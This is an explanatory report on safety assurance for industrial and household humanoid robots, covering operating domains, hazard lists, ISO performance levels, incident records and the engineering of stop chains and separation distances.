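# Safety assurance for household and factory robots that work among people

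## Why robots among people are hard to assure

Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence and before release, that the risk a machine still poses to people is low enough to accept. For most of the history of industrial robots, this relied mainly on a fence. Robots entered American factories in the early 1960s, mainly in car making, and Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, describes the traditional kind as working in cages or cells, away from people, on heavy, repetitive or dangerous jobs. The safety argument for a caged arm is short. Nobody should be inside while the arm has power, and if somebody opens the gate, a switch cuts the power and the arm stops. This argument depends little on what the arm was doing or how well it was programmed.

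### Outside the fence

Without the fence, different parts of that argument fail for different robots. A collaborative arm, built to share a workbench with a person, still has a fixed base, so its designer knows how far it can reach. A mobile robot takes its hazards from room to room, so its designer cannot list everyone who might be nearby, though a wheeled robot usually stays put once it has stopped. A balancing humanoid stays upright only while its controller works, so cutting the power can make it fall on someone. Some models now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint.

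Homes add a further difficulty that comes more from the setting than from the robot. Unlike a factory, which has a floor plan, trained staff and someone responsible for safety, a home may have toddlers, pets, stairs and visitors who have never seen a robot. Companies are building humanoids for both settings, including Agility's Digit 5 for industrial work and 1X's NEO for the household.

The control software is also changing, from programmed motions to learned policies. For a programmed motion, an engineer enters a list of positions and speeds, and the arm repeats it thousands of times. A reviewer can step through the whole path and measure clearances before any person comes near. A learned policy is a neural network, trained on data, that turns sensor readings and instructions into movements. Given camera images and the instruction to put a cup away, it generates a path as it moves rather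 than following one an engineer wrote beforehand.

Many learned policies would return the same movement if they received exactly the same readings twice, so the Mint report's contrast between "deterministic" and "probabilistic" machines is a fair but slightly misleading summary. In practice the readings never repeat exactly, because the light, the clutter and the people keep changing, and no document states which of those changes will alter the movement. A reviewer of a learned policy therefore has no finite list of paths to check.

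### Hazard, risk and the limits of use

A hazard is a possible source of harm. Risk combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* recounts experiments in which the German Aerospace Center had a lightweight robot arm strike soft material such as lamb tissue, in some runs while gripping a screwdriver, knife or needle. Without collision detection, the runs produced deep penetration of soft tissue. The knife is a hazard wherever the robot works, but it carries little risk behind a fence and a great deal at a kitchen counter where a child's face is level with the blade.

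A safety function is a function whose failure would raise the risk of injury. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines one for a small work cell at Siemens, 3 metres by 1.5, where a Unitree G1 humanoid moves one-inch cubes between two stations. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone passing through, guards the open side. If a person or the robot breaks the beams, or somebody presses the emergency stop, the robot must come to a stable, balanced standstill and stay there until a person acknowledges the stop by hand. The G1 also stops for obstacles that its own laser scanner detects. This may make it safer in practice, but the researchers leave it out of the safety argument because they have not established how often it fails or whether it fails independently of everything else.

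A robot's operating domain is the stated set of places, people, tasks and conditions in which someone claims it is safe. For the Siemens cell, it might be one robot, a level floor, small cubes, and adults who enter only from the open side. The Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026), an article on liability law, warns that such domains "are hard to state plainly", which matters because the buyer has to understand them. Moving a robot about a metre can take it outside its domain and make a dance that is harmless in an open room hazardous. In March 2026, a video spread of an entertainment robot at a Haidilao restaurant in Cupertino, California, flinging its arms and sweeping plates and chopsticks off a table until staff held it down. Haidilao explained that staff had brought the robot closer to the diners, in a tight space, at a customer's request, as Boran reports in *The robot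 didn’t go rogue*.

An out-of-distribution situation, or unfamiliar situation, is one unlike those on which the software was trained or tested. For example, a home robot that learned from recordings of adults standing, sitting and walking may mistake a toddler crawling under a blanket for a heap of laundry. An unfamiliar situation can still be inside the operating domain. The maker's stated domain may include family homes with toddlers even if the training data contain no such scene. A good part of the difficulty with learned robots comes from situations that are inside the operating domain but missing from the data.

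### What the reliability scales measure

Engineers rate a safety function by how often it may fail dangerously, which means failing to act when somebody needs it. Two scales are common for machinery. Performance levels (PL), from the standard ISO 13849-1, run from a to e, with e the strictest. Safety integrity levels (SIL) come from the IEC family of standards, and machinery uses levels 1 to 3. For a function in continuous or frequent use, PL d and SIL 2 both cover the band between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The weak end of that band allows one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. PL e and SIL 3 are ten times stricter.

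An hourly failure rate makes less sense for a function that is needed perhaps once a year, such as a brake that must hold a raised arm if the main drive breaks. For such functions, the SIL scale is based on failures per demand, and SIL 2 means the function fails 0.1% to 1% of the times it is needed.

A performance level (PL) applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor to the robot's standstill, and the failure rates of its parts add up. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design for a conventional emergency stop. Its detection part fails dangerously about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour and its decision part 5 × 10⁻⁹ times. Together they use up about 6% of the failure rate that PL e allows, which leaves plenty of room for the last part, a pair of switches that cut the power. In the humanoid cell, the last part is the robot coming to a stop while staying upright, and nobody has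 a failure rate for that. Without one, the whole function has no performance level, however good the light curtain is.

Neither scale gives the robot's rate of injury, although sales material suggests otherwise. If 1,000 robots each work 4,000 hours a year with a stop function that just meets PL d, that function could fail dangerously up to four times a year across the fleet. Each failure hurts someone only if a person gets in the way before anyone notices the fault, so this cause should produce fewer than four injuries a year. But people can also be hurt when the stop function works perfectly. A robot can tip boiling soup over a guest without anyone breaking the light beam that triggers a stop. The rating covers only the stop function as specified, so it leaves out any hazard that no safety function was written to address.

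Industrial arms have an agreed standard for how strict a safety function must be. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sets PL and SIL criteria for each class of robot, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026). Robots that can lose their balance have no equivalent standard yet, but an expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization expects to publish one by mid-2028, according to Mint. Research has not filled this gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards, and that uptake of key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

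### Proof, trial and shutdown

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check whether a stated property, such as the arm never moving while the gate is open, holds in every state that a model of the system allows. The proof does not cover anything the model leaves out, such as a worn brake.

Testing means running the robot, in simulation or in reality, and counting what goes wrong. This measures how often the robot fails in situations like the ones the testers thought to try.

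Fail-safe shutdown is designed to leave a machine in a harmless state when something breaks. For a caged arm, this usually means cutting the power. Cutting the power to a balancing robot may not be safe, because the robot can fall.

Modelling, testing and automatic shutdown can all fail to protect people in an unfamiliar situation. The model may omit the situation, the tests may never have included it, and the shutdown may not trigger because no sensor detects a problem.

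### Deaths and injuries so far

The first robot-related death in the United States happened in a car plant in 1979. A robot arm that fetched parts struck a worker and kept working, and 30 minutes passed before anyone found him. Layne found 41 robot-related deaths in the federal census of fatal work injuries for 1992 to 2017, between one and two a year, with no clear trend. The robot was fixed in place in 34 cases, and in 32 cases it was moving under its own power when it made contact with the victim. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance, often while somebody was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Fences therefore tended to fail when a person had a reason to go inside and left the power on.

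The count is probably incomplete. The census has no separate code for robots, so Layne had to search short written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless", and those descriptions had a shorter length limit before 2011.

Less severe injuries are far more common. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims in that one state. About 85% involved only medical care or up to a week off work. One claim was for a death and six were for permanent total disability, with those six accounting for about half of the total cost. Claims fell by 51% over the two decades, which the researchers cautiously link to better standards and better machines. They also cite 77 severe robot incidents in federal reports from 2015 to 2022. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369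 accidents that injured operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019, more than 95% of them in manufacturing.

These records are of limited use for assessing the robots now moving out of factory cells. Fixed-base machines account for 87% of the Ohio claims and mobile ones for 6%. About three quarters of the claims involve "collaborative" use, but the study's category is broad enough to include ordinary assembly and welding. A fifth of the claims are for strains, for instance from lifting robot parts. The records also do not include how many hours people spent near robots, so the risk per hour cannot be calculated from them.

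The record of incidents involving humanoids consists mostly of viral videos. In Cupertino, the space was tight, and an employee said that someone had also accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance mode, as Ngo (2026) reports in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao hot pot*. In Xinjiang, China, a Unitree G1 kicked a boy in the stomach during a show. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) reports that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother found the staff slow to react. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) describes another G1 that turned towards the front row mid-routine and hit a child in the face with its outstretched arm.

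The most instructive incident for a safety engineer happened in September at a demonstration in China. A humanoid robot kicked towards the engineer operating it, and its second kick knocked the remote control, his means of stopping the robot, out of his hands. He was unhurt, but he had to retrieve the remote before he could regain control, according to Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns*.

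Nobody has published a cause for that kick, or for the behavior of a shop robot in Saratov, Russia, that advanced on a customer with kicking movements after he pushed it. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) points out that the robot's programming, its contact sensors or a person with a remote control could each explain the footage. At least three of the robots in these videos were performing set routines, so it would be a mistake to treat the videos as evidence about learned policies that choose their own tasks. In those cases, the problem was largely that people stood within reach of a limb and nothing on the robot stopped it in time.

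Makers of humanoids say they know of no one whom such a robot has seriously hurt or killed, Mint reports, and none of the later accounts above contradicts them. But people have had very little exposure to these robots. According to Mint, they are only starting to enter factories and warehouses, and Agility's robots at an auto-parts plant work inside a Plexiglas cage. *OUTPUT*, an article on robots in dance, repeats an industry estimate of 2.5 to 3.5 million industrial robots worldwide, yet the American record shows only one or two deaths a year. A few thousand humanoids could therefore be several times as dangerous per machine as industrial robots and still have killed nobody. Hours worked inside a cage test a humanoid's joints and software but provide almost no evidence about its safety around people.

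## Defining the robot's use, its hazards and the safety target

The maker of a robot has to write down what the safety evidence must show before anyone can collect it. For machinery, this work has a standard order. The maker states the operating domain, then lists the hazards and the ways people are likely to misuse the machine. For each hazard, the maker rates how badly it could hurt someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could get out of the way. The maker then removes as much risk as possible through the design itself. To address the remaining risk, the maker sets the safety target, which is a list of safety functions with a required performance level (PL) for each, from a to e.

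### Two example robots

The factory example is a humanoid that carries plastic bins along a warehouse aisle that people also use. It is similar to Digit 5, which the American company Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg, stands 1.81 m tall, reaches up to 2.2 m and can repeatedly lift 22.7 kg, according to the technology site techAU. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, but that earlier Digits had to work behind physical barriers.

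Agility calls the new model "cooperatively safe", meaning it can share a floor with people without a fence. Its sensors detect people, and a separate safety controller makes the robot stop or sit down if someone comes too close. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, says the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects. He also describes the robot's safety computer as part of a safety file that the company is still building, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. A humanoid maker interviewed in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* called cooperative safety a hard problem but said "we have solved it". These claims come from companies that have a commercial interest in selling robots. Agility plans early access for customers in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year.

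The robot in the household example resembles 1X's NEO. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, NEO is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and has a soft body in a knitted suit, which 1X says makes contact with people safer. *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) repeats the manufacturer's figures of about 1.4 m/s for walking speed and 25 kg for carrying capacity. In one of 1X's demonstration videos, NEO takes a mug from a person and carries it to the kitchen. In the household example, the mug is full of fresh coffee and a toddler is standing on the route.

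NEO is only partly autonomous. For a task it has not learned, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee in the United States operates it through a virtual-reality headset. 1X opened pre-orders in October 2025. A year later, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 1X's order page still listed 2026 as the start of American deliveries. Buyers elsewhere will wait until at least 2027.

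### Stating the operating domain

A usable statement for the factory robot might specify a dry, level aisle 3 m wide, closed bins of up to 22.7 kg, adults who have completed site training, no forklifts, and visitors only with an escort. A site manager can enforce each of these conditions, and each one shortens the list of hazards. If a forklift route later crosses the aisle, the safety claim lapses until someone assesses the change.

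Very little of this carries over to a home. A trained worker knows that a flashing light means the robot is about to move, wears safety shoes, can find the emergency stop and may be fired for ignoring the rules. A two-year-old may walk towards the light because it flashes. Visitors could follow a warning if someone gave them one, but a babysitter may first encounter the robot when no other adult is home. Pets need protection and are also a hazard, because the robot could step on a cat sleeping behind it or trip over the cat.

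The measurements used to set safety distances may not apply to everyone in a home. ISO's draft standard for home and service robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), refers to another standard on how fast parts of the human body approach a machine. According to a footnote, makers should consider whether such data suit their intended users, "especially elderly people and children". The draft also primarily covers human safety, so an assessor who follows it may treat pets mostly as obstacles.

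1X narrows NEO's domain by blocking cooking at first and letting owners mark rooms the robot may not enter. Software can enforce both limits. An instruction to keep toddlers away would depend on parents, and a company that sells to families should expect tired parents to forget it.

Classifying a robot by its advertised job makes its risks easy to underrate. The people around it are a better guide. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by a study group of the engineering body IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) list the top risks for nine uses of humanoids. For general home assistants, they list privacy and cybersecurity, overreliance, and limited ability in cluttered rooms. They omit physical safety from that entry, although they call it non-negotiable for childcare robots and warn elsewhere that a falling humanoid of 60 kg or more could trap a toddler, a pet or an elderly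 person. A home assistant in a family with a toddler is near a child all day, even if the family didn't buy it for childcare.

Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, believes that "the path to getting to the home is through industry", according to a Bloomberg report that Claims Journal reprinted. But many household situations, such as a child under a blanket, don't occur in warehouses. The humanoid maker Figure tested its robots in 30 homes they had not seen before, and they finished 56% of the household tasks, Market Business News reports. Figure was measuring task completion, not safety, but the result suggests that learned policies still often fail in ordinary homes.

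### Which standard covers which robot

The operating domain also determines which safety standard applies. Most of these standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which divides robots by where they work and how they move.

| Standard | Covers | Leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial arms and their installation | Risks from travelling around a site | Published |
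| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Balancing robots | Published |
| ISO 26058-1 | Other mobile robots in industrial workplaces | Balancing robots | Working draft |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in industrial workplaces | Homes and public places; robots that an operator steers all the time | Committee draft in June 2026, publication expected in 2028 |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Industrial and medical robots, toys, robots faster than 20 km/h | Final draft in June 2026, to replace the 2014 edition |

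None of these standards currently fully covers the factory humanoid. A proposal published by the British standards body BSI, which led to ISO 25785-1, gives the reasons. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, the truck standard excludes balancing machines, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial sites. The planned standard for other industrial mobile robots will not cover the factory humanoid either, because ISO excludes balancing machines from it.

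ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the committee draft of ISO 25785-1, is meant to close this gap. It applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced, could become unstable without power, and work where public access is restricted or prohibited. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and a later Part 2 will cover installing it for a particular job. The draft excludes hazards from certain dangerous loads, such as acids and molten metal, so a humanoid carrying those would need a separate analysis.

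Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier in the working group. In September 2026 the draft was still in committee review, and ISO's member countries had yet to vote on it. If both schedules hold, Digit 5 will be on general sale some months before the standard is finished. Agility is helping to write the standard, which brings in practical knowledge that few others have but also gives the company a say in the rules its own product will have to meet.

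ISO 13482 covers personal service robots, including home humanoids, and the industrial draft explicitly points to it for household machines. By June 2026, ISO had registered the final draft of the revised edition for formal approval. Its requirements address mechanical stability, collisions, autonomous decisions and instability while carrying loads. However, the only standard devoted to robots that fall over without power does not cover homes. In homes, such robots come under ISO 13482, a general standard that also has to cover exoskeletons and delivery robots. Prather and Keller complain more broadly that most existing robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when they stand still.

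Mchunu repeats a manufacturer's claim that NEO can run at up to 6.2 m/s, or about 22 km/h. If the claim is accurate, NEO's top speed exceeds the 20 km/h limit of the only standard that covers it. A software speed limit for homes would solve this and would be a sensible safety measure anyway.

### Listing hazards and foreseeable misuse

Almost anything about a robot could be a hazard, so assessors examine it systematically. They ask where it stores energy, what it touches and carries, who is nearby, and what changes during start-up, normal work, charging, faults and repair. Repair deserves particular attention because most of the robot deaths in the American census happened during maintenance.

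The factory humanoid's largest hazard is its own weight. If its centre of mass is at about half its height, a fall to the floor releases roughly 1,100 joules, compared with about 250 for the home robot. It can land on anyone within about 2 m, which includes anyone beside it in a 3 m aisle. A full bin dropped from the robot's highest reach would add almost 500 joules. Less obvious hazards include a hand caught between the bin and the shelf, and someone tripping over the robot after it has sat down. Sitting down is a protective response, so a list that covers only normal operation would miss the tripping hazard.

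The maker must also list misuse that it can reasonably foresee. A worker might reach in to steady a tilting bin or hang a jacket over a sensor. Someone in a hurry might squeeze past the robot because it has always stopped before.

In the home, a child may hang from the robot's arm or pull at its knitted suit. A parent may ask it to bring coffee into the nursery. SMARTmania reports that during a journalist's early test, NEO nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, even though a person was steering it. Remote control therefore doesn't remove the fall hazard, and it adds others. The connection may lag or drop. The operator looks through cameras at about adult eye height, so a toddler near the robot's feet may be at the edge of the picture or outside it. 1X promises to blur people in the picture for privacy, which could make it harder to tell which way a child is about to run. Owners can also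 steer the robot from anywhere in the world, without the training an employee might have.

The hot drink shows the limits of working from a checklist. The service-robot draft lists extreme temperatures under the robot's own emissions, next to noise and radiation, but the owner's coffee was hot before the robot touched it. An assessor who reads only the headings could easily conclude that the robot has no hot parts and move on.

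### Rating the risk and assigning performance levels

ISO 13849-1, which defines the performance levels, includes a decision tree that uses three two-way choices to find the required level, from a to e. The possible injury is either slight and reversible, or serious, which includes death. Exposure is either rare or frequent. The person either could avoid the harm under some conditions or has hardly any chance to. The service-robot draft has its own method, and the contents list published by ISO gives its factors as severity, probability of occurrence and possibility of avoidance. The ratings below illustrate the ISO 13849-1 method and are not the companies' own.

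| Hazard | Safety function | Injury | Exposure | Avoidable? | Required PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot falls on a worker, busy aisle | Reach a stable posture before a fall | Serious | Frequent | Hardly | e |
| The same, quiet aisle | The same | Serious | Rare | Hardly | d |
| Factory robot drops a bin from a high shelf, quiet aisle | Keep the grip, or stop lifting when someone approaches | Serious | Rare | Yes | c |
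| Home robot falls on a toddler | Reach a stable posture before a fall | Serious | Frequent | Hardly | e |
| Home robot spills fresh coffee on a toddler | Slow down and keep the mug away from people | Serious | Frequent | Hardly | e |
| The same, lukewarm drink in a sealed flask | The same | Slight | Frequent | Hardly | c |
| Home robot keeps moving after the remote link drops | Stop without help from the operator | Serious | Rare | Hardly | d |

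Designers can calculate in advance how foot traffic in an aisle affects the robot's required performance level. Under ISO 13849-1, exposure can count as rare if people are in the danger zone for no more than a twentieth of the operating time and no more often than once every 15 minutes, whether it is the same person each time or different people. Agility says that Digit 5 can work more than 20 hours a day. For a 20-hour day, the limits are one hour of exposure and 80 passes. Sixty workers who each pass once and spend 20 seconds beside the robot add up to 20 minutes of exposure, which is within both limits if the passes are spread out. Three hundred such passes would exceed both limits and raise the required level for the same robot from d to e.

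The maker should try to change the design before relying on a safety function. In the draft of ISO 13482, the sections on individual hazards generally cover inherently safe design first, then safeguards, then information for the user. A toddler can't understand a warning label, so nearly all of the protection has to come from the design and the safeguards.

A design change can greatly reduce the risk from the coffee. A liquid at 60°C can burn adult skin badly within seconds, while at 50°C it takes minutes, though children's skin burns faster. If the robot can carry drinks only in a sealed flask, and will not accept the flask above a safe temperature, the likely injury becomes slight and the required performance level (PL) falls from e to c. At PL e, the robot would have to recognise small children in cluttered rooms with at most one dangerous failure in ten million hours, which is much harder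 to check than a lid. The lid must be part of the robot's equipment, because if the owner has to remember it, the measure is only an instruction. 1X's own video shows the robot accepting an ordinary mug.

A maker can judge these levels by applying them to a fleet. Suppose 10,000 home robots each run for four hours a day, or 14.6 million hours a year in total. A function that just meets PL e could fail dangerously once or twice a year, and one that just meets PL c about 44 times. Some of those 44 failures could send a child to hospital if the robots were carrying open mugs of fresh coffee, while most would at worst wet a carpet if they were carrying cool drinks in sealed flasks.

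Falling has no comparable fix. A soft cover and a weight of 30 kg reduce the harm, but a toddler may weigh 12 kg and cannot push the robot off. The rating therefore stays at e for a function whose failure rate nobody has established, as the Siemens work cell in the previous section showed. A wheeled base that stays upright without power would remove most of the hazard. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as a bigger safety risk near people than similar machines on wheels. Taken seriously, the design-first rule requires a maker to explain why a robot for level floors needs legs. Stairs are a decent reason in some homes, but the case looks weaker to an assessor for a flat warehouse aisle, even if using one machine for many jobs has commercial advantages.

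The decision tree classes both an amputated finger and a child's death as "serious", so it gives no extra weight to the death. Two competent assessors can also disagree about whether a worker could dodge a falling robot, and the answer changes the required level. Assessors should record the reason for each choice, because a later reviewer cannot check the result from a letter alone.

### Hazards that nobody listed

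A hazard missing from the list gets no safety function, no required performance level and no test, so the robot can meet every requirement and still hurt someone.

Suppose the assessor of the home robot lists collisions but forgets spills. The obvious protection against a collision is to stop when a person comes close. If the robot brakes from 1.4 m/s at 3 m/s², it stops in about a third of a metre, so the stop function would easily pass a collision test. But braking that hard tilts the surface of the coffee by about 17 degrees. In a mug 8 cm wide, the liquid at the front edge rises by about 1.2 cm, and sloshing can carry it higher. A nearly full mug spills forwards, towards the toddler the robot stopped to avoid.

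Makers can find more hazards by asking people who know the setting, such as parents, nurses and maintenance staff, and by adding every near miss to the hazard list, but they cannot show that the list is complete. For a robot that does one job in one cell, an experienced team may come close to a complete list. A general-purpose robot is harder because each new skill, including any it learns after delivery, can bring new hazards.

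A general rule such as "A robot should never harm a human", the bottom line in Prather and Keller's report, can't replace the list, because a computer has no measurement of harm and so can't check the rule. Few people would object to the rule, but somebody still has to decide whether a bruise counts as harm, whether a robot standing still has harmed a child who trips over it, and how far ahead the robot must look for consequences.

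An engineer might replace the rule with a measurable one, such as keeping the mug at least 1 m from every person while the drink is above 50°C. The robot can check this if it can measure the temperature and find every person in the room. But the rule forbids handing the coffee to the person who asked for it, and an exception for that person fails if the toddler climbs onto their lap. A toddler can also run the last metre in about a second, so the robot may break the rule while standing still. Each correction makes the rule longer and gives the sensors more to recognise. An engineer could prove that the robot obeys the final version, but would still have to judge whether obeying it keeps the child from being burned.

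## Stopping a robot arm before or during contact

Engineers have two rules for an arm with a fixed base that a machine can check. Under separation monitoring, the arm must come to rest before a person can reach it. Under force limiting, the arm may touch someone, but only at a speed that should not hurt them. Both rules limit the arm's speed and depend on hardware that can stop the motors when the arm exceeds the limit.

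### From the sensor to the motors

A laser scanner near the floor can guard a robot arm at a workbench. The scanner sweeps a beam around the area and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. If something comes too close, the scanner switches off two output signals. A safety controller, a small computer with a short, fixed program, reads both signals and switches off two inputs on each motor drive, the unit that feeds current to a motor. The motor then produces no torque. This function is called safe torque off (STO). The drive stays powered, according to Motion Control Tips.

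Measurements inside the arm can also stop it. *Safe Torque OFF (STO)*, a page from the robot maker Epson's manual, describes a relay that disconnects the motors when a monitored value exceeds its limit. In a well-designed safety chain, the arm can move only while it receives the signals that permit movement, so a cut cable stops it just as an approaching person does.

The chain has two channels because either can fail without anyone noticing. For example, a relay contact can weld shut, and the circuit will look normal until somebody needs to stop the arm. Suppose each channel fails this way once in a million hours. Over a year of continuous running, a single channel has about a 0.9% chance of failing, while two independent channels have about a 0.008% chance of both failing. If the controller also tests both channels every day and stops the arm when it finds a fault, both would have to fail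 on the same day, which has a chance of about 2 in 10 million per year.

That last figure is too low. If 2% of failures affect both channels at once, perhaps because water gets into a shared connector, the yearly chance rises to about 2 in 10,000. More frequent testing does little about such common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several protective layers. Separate cable routes and different types of component help more.

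Each link also adds to the reaction time. In this example, the scanner needs 60 milliseconds for two sweeps, the controller 20 and the drives 20, for a total of 0.1 seconds before the arm begins to brake.

Designers keep the learned policy out of the safety chain that stops the arm. The policy sends movement commands to the drives, and the safety controller independently controls whether the motors can have torque. Nobody can give a failure rate for the policy, so a stop that relied on it could not have a performance level (PL). With a separate chain, an assessor can assume that the policy might command anything, including full speed towards a person, and need only check that the chain would stop the arm. The developer can then retrain the policy without invalidating that check, as long as the arm's speed, load and stopping performance stay within the assessed limits.

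The safety controller acts only on the few quantities it measures, such as distance, speed and joint position, so it cannot detect that the arm is holding a knife. An engineer could add a camera and a neural network to recognise knives, but if the stop depends on that network, the network becomes part of the safety chain and engineers must establish its failure rate too.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires PL d or SIL 2 for most industrial arms, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. PL b or SIL 1 is enough for an arm with no more than 10 kg of moving mass, 50 N of force and 250 mm/s of speed. The new edition also covers the safety settings, using checksums to reveal any changes. A checksum would not catch a mistake in the original settings, such as an engineer typing 0.14 m instead of 1.4 m for the distance at which a scanner triggers a stop. The scanner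 would then trigger the stop far too late, even with every component working.

### Three kinds of stop

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, and Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* matches each to a function of the motor drive.

| Category | Drive function | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe torque off (STO) | Loses motor torque at once, then coasts or stops on its mechanical brakes |
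| 1 | Safe stop 1 (SS1) | Brakes under motor power, then loses torque |
| 2 | Safe stop 2 (SS2) | Brakes under motor power and holds its position with the motors on |

A category 0 stop may not be the safest, even though it needs little to work, because a motor without torque does not brake. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes safe torque off (STO) as a way to help prevent an unintended start, not to stop a motor. Synapticon's *Safe stop functions* points out that coasting lengthens the stopping distance, so people have to stay further away. Synapticon has a commercial interest in this point because it sells more advanced drives.

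Mechanical brakes shorten the stop, but they act on each joint separately. ManualsLib's *A Glossaries*, from a robot arm's manual, warns that the arm may leave its programmed path during a category 0 stop because each joint brakes as fast as it can. Gravity can also pull an unsupported load down by up to 5 cm if the brakes take a tenth of a second to close. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 adds a requirement that the arm hold a safe position when its power fails.

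In a category 1 stop, the arm follows its path while it brakes. According to the same manual, the power goes off once the arm stands still or after one second. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety subfunctions* describes a simple version, in which a safety relay disconnects the torque after a delay. The weakness is that the drives have to keep working after the danger has appeared. If they fail to brake, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels another metre before the one-second timer cuts the power. A better design checks that the arm is slowing down and removes the torque early if it is not.

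A category 2 stop suits an arm that pauses while someone walks past. The motors hold the position precisely, as *Safe motion standard EN 61800-5-2* explains, and the arm can resume quickly. Because the motors still have power, a fault could move the arm, so a separate function, the safe operating stop, checks that the arm does not drift from its resting position.

The stopping distance depends on the arm's speed, its load and how far it is extended. For robots without a built-in limit on stopping time or distance, the 2025 edition requires measurements at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum for each. A designer who uses the stopping distance of an empty, folded arm will let people come too close.

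### Stopping before contact

The separation distance is how far the nearest moving part must be from a person when the person triggers the stop. It has five parts:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z

The example uses an arm moving towards a person at 1.0 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking time of 0.4 seconds.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Adult walking at 1.6 m/s | Child running at 3 m/s |
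|---|---|---|---|
| S_h, the person's travel until the arm stops | Person's speed × 0.5 s | 0.8 m | 1.5 m |
| S_r, the arm's travel before it brakes | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
| S_s, the arm's travel while it brakes | ½ × 1.0 m/s × 0.4 s | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| C, how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | Set by the sensor and its position | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Z, uncertainty about both positions | Sum of the measurement errors | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
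| S, the separation distance | Sum | 1.4 m | 2.1 m |

The braking distance includes a factor of one half because an arm that slows evenly averages half its starting speed. The person keeps walking during both the reaction and the braking, so their travel makes up more than half of the total. A faster sensor therefore shortens both the arm's travel and the person's.

Typical installations do not measure how fast people approach. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) attributes the assumed approach speed of 1.6 m/s to ISO 13855 and calculates a separation distance of about 0.8 m for a small arm moving at 0.5 m/s. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the usual three zones, in which the arm runs at full speed, runs at reduced speed or stops.

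Some published distances are underestimates. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a distance of only 0.236 m for a UR10e arm with a maximum speed of 5 m/s. This figure leaves out the intrusion allowance and the uncertainty about the person's position, as the survey notes. It also combines the 5 m/s speed with a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 50 mm. An arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds travels 250 mm, so that stopping time and distance would only fit a starting speed of about 1 m/s.

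A controller that measures the gap continuously can turn the calculation around and ask how fast the arm may move. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses separation this way. If a is the arm's braking rate, T the reaction time and v_h the person's speed, solving the equation for the arm's speed gives:

v = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C − Z)) − aT − v_h

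The arm in the example brakes at 2.5 m/s². It may move at 1.0 m/s when an adult is 1.4 m away and at about 0.62 m/s when the adult is 1.0 m away. At 0.46 m it must stand still, so a robot that follows only this rule cannot hand someone a tool.

### Limiting the harm of contact

A robot working at closer range must move slowly enough for contact to be tolerable. The speed limit usually comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct the calculation behind it. They treat the robot as a single mass, m_R, and the affected part of the body as another, m_H, connected by a spring of stiffness k that represents soft tissue.

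The robot arrives at speed v while the person stands still. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which must be m_R v / (m_R + m_H) because momentum is conserved. At that moment the force on the body is greatest, so whether the arm bounces off afterwards makes no difference to the peak. The two masses have together lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) is the reduced mass. That energy is now in the spring, and a spring under force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the speed limit:

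v = F / √(μk)

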